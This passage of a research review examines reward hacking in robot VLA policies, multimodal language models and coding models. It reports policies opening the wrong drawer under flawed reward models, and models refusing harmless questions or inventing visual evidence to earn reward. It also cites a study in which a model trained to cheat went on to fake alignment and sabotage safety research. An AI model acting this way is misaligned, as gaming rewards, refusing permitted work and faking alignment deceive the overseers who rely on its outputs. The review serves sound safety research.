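The team attributes the gap of about eight points to flaws in the generated video and considers it small enough for judging policies. The simple average of the six generated-video figures is 81 per cent, so the gap may be nearer six points. The gap was largest for the plug, where success depends on contact, and absent for the towels, which the judge assessed poorly in both kinds of video.

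These figures don't account for videos that show the wrong outcome. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated attempt end as the real one would. When the π0.5 policy ran inside GE-Sim 2.0, the simulated outcome matched the real one in 81 per cent of episodes. At that rate, a judge that reads 79 per cent of videos correctly, with errors independent of the simulator's, would reach the right verdict only about 68 per cent of the time.

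Even so, the overall success rate in the simulator came within one percentage point of the real rate, because false successes and false failures nearly cancelled out. The simulator is therefore useful for estimating how well a finished policy performs. The errors do not cancel out in training, because false successes make wrong actions more common and false failures make good actions rarer. They were still tolerable in a mild form of training, in which the team kept only high-scoring simulated attempts and trained the policy to imitate them alongside the original demonstrations. Average real success on three tasks rose from 41.7 to 56.7 per cent.

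### Choosing among 75 predicted outcomes

In these experiments, the policy, the world model and the judge all affect the result, so it is hard to isolate the effect of prediction errors. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, without training, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A fixed π0.5 policy proposed up to 75 chunks of actions, and a simulator predicted the result of each. The robot followed the highest-scoring chunk for five control steps, then the process repeated.

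The test used 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, the benchmark that counts unsafe attempts as failures, with ten attempts at each. Every candidate's score was

R = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · T

where S is a safety score from −1 to 0, with 0 meaning no predicted violation, and T is a progress score from −1 to 1. Progress includes moving towards the right object, grasping it, lifting it and carrying it to its goal.

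The team used the MuJoCo physics simulator both to run the attempts and to predict their outcomes, so the predictions could be exact. The team then introduced three kinds of error into the predictions alone. The first added random noise to each object's predicted position, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without a violation.

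| Simulator used to choose | Candidates | Safe completions | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| All three errors pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The flawed simulators still helped slightly overall. They produced about half the increase in safe completions that accurate prediction did, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

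Scoring more candidates makes it more likely that the winner is chosen because of an error in its score. If the candidates were equally good and their scores had random, normally distributed errors, the winner's score would be too high by an average of 1.2 standard deviations with five candidates and 2.4 with 75. In the experiment with noisy positions, the actions chosen from 75 candidates had an average predicted score of 0.190 but scored 0.020 in the accurate simulator.

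Some cases got worse as the search widened. In the hardest tasks involving a person, when the predictions exaggerated the arm's response, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completions from 82 to 70 per cent and increased violations from 10 to 18 per cent. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, and chance alone would produce a change in safe completions at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 18 attempts per case, the fall was similar, from 77 to 64 per cent.

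Khattar and colleagues chose this group and their other striking examples after seeing the results, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. They also note that the group's average predicted score fell as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. This group is therefore not a clear case of the predicted score rising while the real result worsens.

Placing a frying pan is a better example. With noisy positions, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, though it did so every time with accurate predictions.

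### Why a safety filter misses these actions

The robot can discard every candidate action with a predicted violation and choose the best of the rest. This prevents a high progress score from outweighing a predicted violation, but the robot can still choose an unsafe action that the simulator predicts to be safe.

Every candidate with no predicted violation has a safety score of 0, so these candidates differ only in their progress scores. If the original scoring rule picks one of them, it must have the highest progress score in that group, so the filter would pick it too.

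Khattar and colleagues tested the filter on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the noisy predictions. It picked an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from difficult moments that the smaller search skipped. With 5 candidates, the filter rejected every option at 268 decisions, which the team left out of the count, while with 75 it always accepted at least one. Under the original rule, such unsafe choices also rose with the number of candidates when the simulated arm responded wrongly, from 17 to 50 for the weak arm and from 16 to 42 for the strong one.

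### Softer selection and new weights

Another remedy is to stop always taking the top score. In soft selection, the program picks candidate i with probability

p(i) ∝ exp( k · Rᵢ / σ )

where σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision and k sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. This is the reweighting formula from the theory of regularised training, applied to 75 candidates, with k/σ in place of 1/β. At k = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very high k the top one always wins.

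| Error in the simulator | Safe completions, top score | Safe completions, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions (k = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak (k = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong (k = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

These are favourable settings out of the four that the team tried, and no single setting was best for every error. With the two arm errors, soft selection produced more safe completions than the 49.8 per cent achieved by always taking the top score from the accurate simulator. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that a score based on only the next five steps is a flawed guide to the whole task, even when the predictions are exact.

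The team also recalibrated the score by choosing new safety and progress weights that gave the best results in the accurate simulator. In the group that had fallen from 82 to 70 per cent, safe completions with the new weights and soft selection rose from 80 to 86 per cent as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75.

It was much less successful elsewhere. For the strong arm, across 57 cases not used for fitting, safe completions rose only from 52.3 per cent with soft selection under the original weights to 53.9 per cent. For the weak arm, they fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent, and violations rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent. With noisy positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, so the program ignored predicted violations. Safe completions rose by about two points, but violations rose by 0.7 points. Fitting the weights also requires accurate outcomes, which a developer with only a flawed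 simulator would have to get from real attempts.

### From choosing actions to training a policy

The policy in this study never changed, so the differences at a given number of candidates come from the simulator's errors. The study is therefore good evidence that searching with wrong predictions can lose the benefits of accurate ones and sometimes do harm. But the effect on training could be larger or smaller.

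Selecting from 75 candidate actions can make an action at most 75 times as common at any one decision, and the next decision draws on the same unchanged policy. Training changes the policy, so if a simulator wrongly rewards a rim grip, the next round of practice contains more rim grips. Further training can reinforce them until the robot uses little else.

The kind of error also matters. When the robot chooses once from 75 noisy scores, a single score that is too high by chance can decide the action. Training averages over many attempts, so independent, random errors tend to cancel out, and noisy positions might do less damage in training than in selection. An arm that always responds too strongly in the simulator produces the same error every time a situation recurs, and averaging doesn't remove it. World models that predict success after near misses also make systematic errors. Khattar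 and colleagues' results with random noise may therefore overstate the danger to training, while their results with the wrongly simulated arms may understate it.

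## Whether language and imitation pretraining restrains gaming

Labels, reward models, success checks and simulators all contain errors, but an error does harm only if the policy finds behaviour that exploits it. Any part of a VLA's pretrained prior might make that behaviour harder to find, whether it is the tendency to produce certain actions, the ability to interpret instructions or the information about what people want.

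### The case for restraint

Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, make this case and plan their training around it. Theirs is a concept paper, with a design but no experiments yet. They would fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations from their own robot and then let it practise in a world model. Instead of pictures, this world model predicts embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the VLA's vision encoder turns each image. The reward at every step is

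r = −(1/d) · ‖z − z_goal‖²

where z is the current embedding, z_goal is the embedding of an image of the finished task, and d is the number of entries in each.

This would be a risky reward for an untrained policy. An image of a finished stack of blocks may also show the robot's arm, so moving the arm there without a block could reduce the distance. Mastouri Kashani and colleagues warn that the distance may not shrink steadily as the task progresses, and that images of the same finished task can look quite different. They expect the reward to work anyway because the policy can already stack blocks. Reinforcement learning then only has to refine its movements rather than discover them, so the exact shape of the reward matters less. They would also keep the imagined attempts short and hold the policy near its pretrained behaviour, partly to limit exploitation of the world model's errors. They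 would freeze most of the language model's weights to preserve its pretrained knowledge.

The paper understates the case for this view. Training makes a failure more common only if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, and a competent policy's attempts score higher on average. The first drawer policy in the CriticHack experiments had an average score of 0.32, while its wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61, so training would favour them. Suppose a policy with the same scores for each outcome succeeded 95 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 1 per cent of the time. Its average would be about 0.62, and weak optimisation against the same reward model would make wrong-drawer attempts slightly rarer.

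The published cases are also consistent with this. Policies that started from demonstrations have opened the wrong drawer, dropped corn beside the pot and pushed a can that people would have lifted. These failures are much more ordinary than flipping a brick to collect a grasping reward.

### Habits of action

If staying close to human behaviour prevents gaming, policies that exploit their reward should end up further from their starting point than policies that don't. Luo and colleagues measured this distance for the drawer policies. For each decision, a policy turns noise into movement in five steps, and at each step the trained and original networks output slightly different means. The distance measure, called the divergence, is the sum of the squared differences between these means, divided by twice the noise variance.

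Policies trained from the first starting policy diverged from it by an average of 2.46 nats per decision when trained on Robometer and 2.33 when trained on true completion. The ranges across eight runs of each overlapped almost entirely, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10 percentage points under Robometer and by 2 under true completion. The divergences were similar partly because the training program adjusted its learning rate to aim for a fixed divergence at each update. Still, a developer who monitored only divergence would have had no warning of the larger rise in failures under Robometer.

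The table shows results during training for the second starting policy. It compares Robometer with a combined reward, which multiplies Robometer's score by the score from the classifier trained on labelled attempts.

| Reward | Training attempts | Divergence per decision (nats) | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 1,260 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
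| Robometer | 2,520 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer | 3,780 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Robometer | 5,040 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Combined | 1,260 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| Combined | 5,040 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping early would have produced fewer wrong-drawer failures, but also fewer successes. After a quarter of the training, there were about two extra wrong-drawer failures for every three extra successes. By the end there was less than one for every two, so stopping early would, if anything, have worsened the trade-off. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimisation only slows the growth of these failures. The combined reward moved the policy slightly further from its starting point without increasing them.

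A constraint on distance misses this kind of error because opening the upper drawer is already common. Robometer training raised it from 14 to 25 per cent of attempts for the first starting policy, which requires a divergence of only about 0.04 nats between the two sets of outcomes. The same increase for a trick that the starting policy performed once in a million attempts would require about 1.2 nats, nearly 30 times as much.

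A strict penalty could therefore rule out the trick and still permit the wrong drawer. A penalty strict enough to rule out the wrong drawer would also rule out the improvement, because raising successes from 17 to 27 per cent requires a change of about 0.03 nats, roughly the same as the harmful change. Physical Intelligence's anchoring of RL Token to the VLA's proposed movements has the same limitation, since the penalty depends on how far the arm moves from the proposal and not on which object it reaches.

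Reinforcement learning can also change imitated habits more than the case for restraint assumes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA, an open VLA with a seven-billion-parameter language model, to put objects on a plate in simulation. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Another learned by PPO after a brief warm-up on 140 demonstrations. During training, the PPO policy covered more of the workspace and turned its gripper to a wider range of angles, while the imitator's movements clustered along the planner's paths. The wider range was useful here because the policy learned to recover from failed grasps, but it also means that RL did more than refine the demonstrated movements.

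The warm-up mainly sped up training, cutting the number of practice steps the policy needed by about half. OpenVLA performed poorly at first without it but reached a similar reward in the end. The reward in this experiment was accurate, so both starting points led to good behaviour. If the reward had been flawed, a better start might only have led the policy to exploit the flaw sooner.

### Grasp of instructions

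A policy that connects the words "middle drawer" to the right handle should rarely open the wrong drawer, so training would have fewer such failures to amplify. The second drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 17 per cent of attempts. If better understanding cut this to 2 per cent and turned the difference into successes, with every score unchanged, the reweighting formula would put wrong-drawer failures at 6 per cent instead of 46 at 1/β = 5, and at 18 per cent instead of 75 at 1/β = 20. The benefit would be large even though Robometer would still score the wrong drawer higher. But the calculation assumes that the understanding survives training.

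Liu, Gao and colleagues offer the best evidence on this point. Their simulator gave the policy a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. They then changed the conditions in 15 ways that training had not covered. These changes fall into three groups, and the figures below are averages over the tests in each group.

| Change at test time | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
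|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% |
| Vision: unseen tables, shifting textures, image noise | 64% | 77% |
| Semantics: new objects, receptacles and wordings, or a choice between objects | 54% | 73% |
| Execution: new starting positions, or an object that moves mid-attempt | 40% | 78% |

Reinforcement learning gave higher success than imitation in every group, but it started from a higher level, so the share of normal success that each policy kept is a fairer measure of robustness. Both kept 82 per cent under visual changes. Under semantic changes, reinforcement learning kept 78 per cent and imitation kept 69. Under execution changes, reinforcement learning kept 83 per cent and imitation kept 51. Reinforcement learning was therefore much more robust than imitation to changes in movement, moderately more robust to changes in objects and words, and equally robust to changes in appearance.

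Liu, Gao and colleagues tested whether a policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning would grasp the wrong object. During training, the table held only a plate and one other object, so the policy could have earned the full reward while ignoring the object's name. For the test, they put two familiar objects on the table and named one. A policy that ignored the name would have chosen correctly about half the time. The fine-tuned policy grasped the named object in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 80 per cent for the policy trained only by imitation. With two unfamiliar objects, the figures were 75 and 66 per cent. The policy evidently still linked names to objects after fine-tuning.

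This is encouraging, with two reservations. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared the trained policy with an imitator, not with OpenVLA as it was before practice, so some understanding may have been lost. More importantly, their reward never gave credit for the wrong object and had no bearing on the choice between objects, whereas Robometer rewards the wrong drawer. It is easier for a policy to keep following instructions under a reward that ignores them than under one that favours breaking them.

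Fine-tuning can also erase skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a VLA new tasks one after another. After learning six LIBERO tasks, the robot learned four more in turn, using ten demonstrations of each new task and five saved demonstrations of every earlier one. One version imitated the demonstrations. The other used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each recorded moment, the policy proposed eight chunks of movement, and the program scored them on how closely they matched the operator's.

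In LIBERO-Goal, success on a task fell by an average of 25 points with imitation and 3 with reinforcement learning as the robot learned later tasks. All the tasks in that group take place in the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. Reinforcement learning helped less on long tasks, where the falls were 17 and 13 points, and on a real arm, where they were 18 and 6. A likely reason for the smaller falls is that reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour the policy already produces, while imitation pulls the policy towards recordings that may be quite unlike its own behaviour.

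But this reward measures resemblance to a demonstration, and the policy keeps training on saved recordings of its old tasks. The result doesn't show that a VLA trained without such recordings and rewarded only for success would retain the meaning of its instructions. RECAP restarts from the pretrained networks each round, which should at least keep forgetting from building up between rounds.

### When the judge misreads the instruction

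A VLA that follows instructions well can still learn from a reward model that makes poor use of them. To test how much Robometer's scores depend on the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded drawer attempts with different instructions but the same images.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Score when the middle drawer was opened | Score when only the upper drawer was opened |
|---|---|---|
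| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer recognised the action, scoring every drawer attempt close to zero when the instruction was about a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one scored higher than before, and attempts that opened the top one scored slightly lower. RoboReward had the same weakness. With an instruction to open the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one.

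Scoring each attempt under both instructions and subtracting, to try to cancel the error, would rank the wrong-drawer attempt above the correct one. A correct attempt would earn 0.68 − 0.75, or −0.07, and a wrong-drawer attempt 0.62 − 0.60, or +0.02. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on attempts that apply the same action to another object in the scene, so that the model must identify which object the instruction refers to in order to score well.

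LIV, the older reward model that Luo's team used to train some of the noise selectors, had trouble with colour. When the robot had to stack the bright red cube and the decoy was blue, wrong stacks rose from 28 to 69 per cent of attempts across four training runs, and correct ones fell from 32 to 6 per cent. When the decoy was nearly red, LIV caused no clear increase in wrong stacks, the opposite of what one would expect if the problem were similar colours. A model trained on language can therefore fail at distinctions that seem trivial to a person, and its mistakes are hard to predict.

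These results complicate the idea that language pretraining is a safeguard. Developers use vision-language models both as the base of the policy and as the judge. If both come from similar pretraining, they may share weaknesses. Where they do, the policy understands no better than the judge, so it has no basis for resisting the judge's error.

### Knowledge of what people want

Language models are the natural place to test whether knowledge of what people want prevents gaming, because they have learned far more about human wishes than any robot policy and their training rewards them for text, the medium in which they can best express that knowledge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-VL, the model family on which RoboReward and Robometer are built.

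In the main task, models were given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues trained models of four sizes with three rewards. The first was based only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. The second also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added credit for words describing visual evidence. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, then judged whether each answer showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question or inventing something in the image.

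| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Some of these answers might have been bad before reinforcement learning. To check, Yao and colleagues looked separately at questions on which the trained model earned more reward than its predecessor. In several settings, with both small and large models, hacking was more common in the trained model's answers to these questions than in its answers overall. This is consistent with training creating new failures, not just preserving old ones.

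Larger models hacked less, which fits the idea that a better prior helps. But most of the improvement came by eight billion parameters, and going from eight to 32 billion reduced hacking by less than one percentage point under the crudest reward. At 32 billion parameters, that reward still made answers worse in 55 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26 per cent when the reward used answer keywords. In these results, a two-billion-parameter model with the better reward hacks more often than a 32-billion-parameter model with the worse one, so neither size nor reward design can substitute for the other.

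Wang and colleagues expect greater capability to make hacking worse, because a stronger policy is better at finding behaviour that the evaluator overrates. Both views may be right under different conditions. The easiest exploit in Yao's task was to refuse everything, which a small model can find as easily as a large one. Capability would be more dangerous where the exploit takes skill to discover, such as tampering with a test or choosing a misleading camera angle.

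Adding more information to the reward didn't reliably help. The evidence check raised hacking at every size, probably because a model can mention objects without having looked for them. On a separate chart-reading task, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent when a vision-language model judged whether the evidence was real. Because the tasks differ, the comparison is suggestive at best.

The rate of hacking also depended on the training method. In an extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group much as *SimpleVLA-RL* does, produced hacking in 48 to 53 per cent of answers, while another method, RLOO, produced it in 67 to 68 per cent. Yao and colleagues think that GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group weakens the effect of extreme rewards. In all these experiments a model served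 as the final judge, without large-scale human labelling, and every trained model came from one family, so the exact rates may not generalise.

Pretraining can even supply the shortcut. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, rewarding it almost entirely for correct answers. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often its answer stayed the same. The share was 75 to 78 per cent early in training, then jumped to about 91 per cent between roughly training steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly identical results. Xu attributes the change to the model's reliance on patterns it had already learned from language about which answers are likely.

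Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever a correct answer stayed the same after the shuffling. Penalties of 1 and 2 lowered the share of unchanged answers to 67 and 48 per cent, and accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 61 and 55. Xu's explanation is that guessing had inflated the original accuracy, but some of the drop may be a response to a flaw in the penalty. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, which a penalty of 1 reduced to zero if shuffling left the answer unchanged. A wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1. The model therefore got more reward by answering wrongly when a question could be answered from a single frame.

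The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Xu introduced it before the jump, the share of unchanged answers ended at 60 per cent. Applying the same penalty for the same number of steps after the habit had settled left the share between 78 and 88 per cent. This is a case study of one model, but a robot could plausibly develop a similar habit. If it is trained to pick up a blue mug that is nearly always on the left, it can usually earn the reward by reaching left without checking the colour. A correction would probably work best before that habit forms.

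A language model's knowledge of what people want is in the same network that writes the answer that earns the reward. A VLA's training does not directly tie that knowledge to movement, so if the knowledge fails to prevent gaming in text, there is little reason to rely on it in a robot. The evidence is indirect, because Yao's and Xu's models answered questions and did not control robots.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

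A more worrying possibility is that a model that learns to exploit one reward becomes less trustworthy in general. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported this in a language model. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through training documents or prompts, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also pretended to be aligned in 50 per cent of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases on another. Changing the training instructions so that cheating no longer implied wider misconduct reduced this other misconduct but not the cheating.

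By contrast, the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat in some ways, and sometimes found new ways in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. It mostly sought reward where it was easy to get. Gaming therefore doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. Whether it does may depend on how the model learns about cheating, or on what it already associates with cheating.

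That second possibility matters for robots. A language model has been trained on many accounts of cheating and of the kind of people who cheat, so learning to cheat might bring other traits with it. Opening the wrong drawer has no such associations, so a policy can learn to do it without learning anything about deceiving its judge. Such spread seems less likely in a small policy without language than in a VLA, and less likely in a VLA whose reward is wrong by accident than in a language model already trained on descriptions of the exploit.

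The robot experiments on reward errors measured task outcomes and particular side effects, so they don't show whether a VLA that learns to game one reward becomes more likely to game others. In a small test, researchers could train a VLA on a flawed reward for a drawer task, then give it unrelated tasks, each with a different loophole and an accurate measure of success. If it used those loopholes more than a copy trained on a correct drawer reward, the gaming would have spread. If the VLA could still answer questions, researchers could also give it the tests they use on language models.

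### The comparison that would separate the explanations

None of this evidence isolates the effect of pretraining. Luo's policies learned from a flawed reward but received no instructions. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained a VLA that takes instructions, but with an accurate reward. Yao and colleagues varied model size and reward quality, but their models didn't control robots.

A direct comparison would use one task, such as the drawer, and three kinds of policy: a VLA, a policy that learns from the same robot demonstrations without language pretraining, and a policy with neither demonstrations nor pretraining. Each would train once on Robometer's scores and once on true completion, and the simulator would count wrong-drawer failures separately from clumsy ones. The difference between the two versions of each policy would measure the effect of the flawed reward, so a policy that is better at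 opening drawers would have no advantage in the comparison.

If the VLA opened the wrong drawer less often before reinforcement learning, it would probably do so less often afterwards, whether or not it was less prone to gaming the reward during training. Researchers could match the starting rates by choosing demonstrations or scenes, then run the VLA again without matching to measure the effect of its lower starting rate. A version of the VLA that received a meaningless instruction would separate the benefit of language from that of a larger network. The untrained policy might never open any drawer. Starting some attempts with the gripper already near a handle would help, much as Popov's team started attempts partway through a successful stack.

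The computing time looks manageable. Each of the main training runs by Liu, Gao and colleagues took about 42 hours on one GPU. Luo's team used eight runs per reward to measure the extra wrong-drawer failures to within about three percentage points. Sixteen 42-hour VLA runs, eight for each of two rewards, would take about 670 GPU-hours, plus the time to score the attempts.

If pretraining restrains gaming by giving the policy a better start, the VLA's advantage should shrink or disappear once the starting rates match. If the policy's understanding of the instruction counteracts the reward during training, the advantage should remain even with matched starting rates, but vanish when the instruction is meaningless. If the reward outweighs anything the policy learned beforehand, enough training should lead all the policies to the upper drawer.
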